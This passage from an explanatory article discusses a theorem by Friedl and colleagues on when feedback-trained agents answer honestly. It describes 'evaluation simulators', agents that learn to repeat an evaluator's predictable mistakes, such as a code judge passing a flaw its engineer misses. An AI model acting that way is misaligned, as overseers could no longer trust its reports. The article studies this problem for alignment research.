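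By this definition, a system that thinks the diamond is 51% likely to be in the room is honest if it says yes, though the owner would probably want to know about the 49% chance that the diamond is missing. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition because language models usually make plain assertions, and they note that other readings of a question would require other definitions.

### When correct feedback is enough

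The paper also contains a positive result. If an agent's observations settle the value of $Y$ and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change to its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of that environment. In the true model, the true value of $Y$ has probability 1 given the observations. As the agent's model gets closer to the true one, it eventually gives that value a probability above one half, and from then on the agent's best guess is right. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answers affect nothing except its own utility.

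Correct feedback encourages honesty even when the agent can't know the answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he earns a reward for each call that a perfect video review confirms, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely correct. He will be wrong about 1% of the time, but he has no incentive to say anything he doesn't believe.

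Mistakes in the feedback can remove this incentive. If the review reverses 1% of verdicts at random, the most likely verdict is still the true one. But if it always misses a particular kind of offside, a referee who has noticed this will score better by repeating the mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable at getting the reward is dishonest. It becomes an evaluation simulator, their term for a human simulator extended to include evaluators that aren't human.

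### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose instead that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator, provided that the strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. Write $E$ for the answer the evaluator believes to be right. The proof compares two goals:

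$$U = 1 \ \text{ if } D \text{ is the most likely value of } Y, \qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \ \text{ if } D = E$$

with both equal to 0 otherwise. In training, $E$ always equals the most likely value of $Y$, so the same answers are best for both goals. Now take an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly in every situation. It has a perfect score in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Outside training there is at least one situation in which $E$ is wrong, and there the agent repeats the evaluator's mistake. One of their examples is a model that judges whether code is correct. It learns from an engineer whose labels are all accurate, and then meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

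Together with the result on predictable mistakes, this leaves the trainers with a dilemma. Training may produce the simulator if they leave out the situations that fool the evaluator, but if they include those situations and the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, a perfect score requires simulating the evaluator. The vault's trainers face the same choice about whether to include thefts that nobody can detect.

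The theorem concerns what training may produce and gives no probability, so it is compatible with the experiments in which probes trained on easy questions mostly kept tracking the truth on harder ones. It does rule out the guarantee that the worst-case standard requires.

Friedl and colleagues summarize their result as one about feedback-based strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour. But the theorem itself assumes that the strategy is "indifferent", meaning that it might output any agent with the best possible score in training. A consistency penalty on answers about unlabelled episodes depends only on behaviour, but it is meant to separate agents that do equally well on the labelled questions. If it succeeds, the theorem doesn't apply.

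Penalties on description length, computation time or internal structure are outside the theorem for the same reason, if they favour one of the two agents. Friedl and colleagues don't analyse such penalties, and they define an agent as a map from situations to ways of answering, so their model doesn't include the number of parameters or the running time. But their definition of a training strategy allows developers to change the architecture and the learning algorithm, and they suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

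Adding a penalty isn't enough to escape the theorem, however. A strategy counts as indifferent if it may output either agent *for all the developers know*, so it is still indifferent if a developer adds a penalty without knowing which agent it favours. To escape the theorem, she has to show that the penalty is lower for the honest agent, which ARC's builder has been unable to do in the worst case.

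Christiano and colleagues observed in 2021 that trainers seem to need information beyond a reporter's behaviour, because many reporters get a good loss and some of them behave badly on other inputs. The 2026 theorem makes this observation precise and extends it to any fallible evaluator. It strengthens the reason to look for penalties, but it provides no evidence about whether a suitable one exists.

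Extending the theorem to penalties would take some work, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. An honest agent then has no long correspondence between variables to store, so ARC's main counterexample to a penalty on description length can't arise. But the evaluator's judgement, $E$, is also one of the variables. The honest agent looks up the most likely value of $Y$, and the simulator looks up the most likely value of $E$, which is much like borrowing the predictor's model of people. A length penalty might be almost the same for both operations. A general proof that penalties fail would have to add lengths and running times to the diagrams and allow the two models to use different variables, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work.
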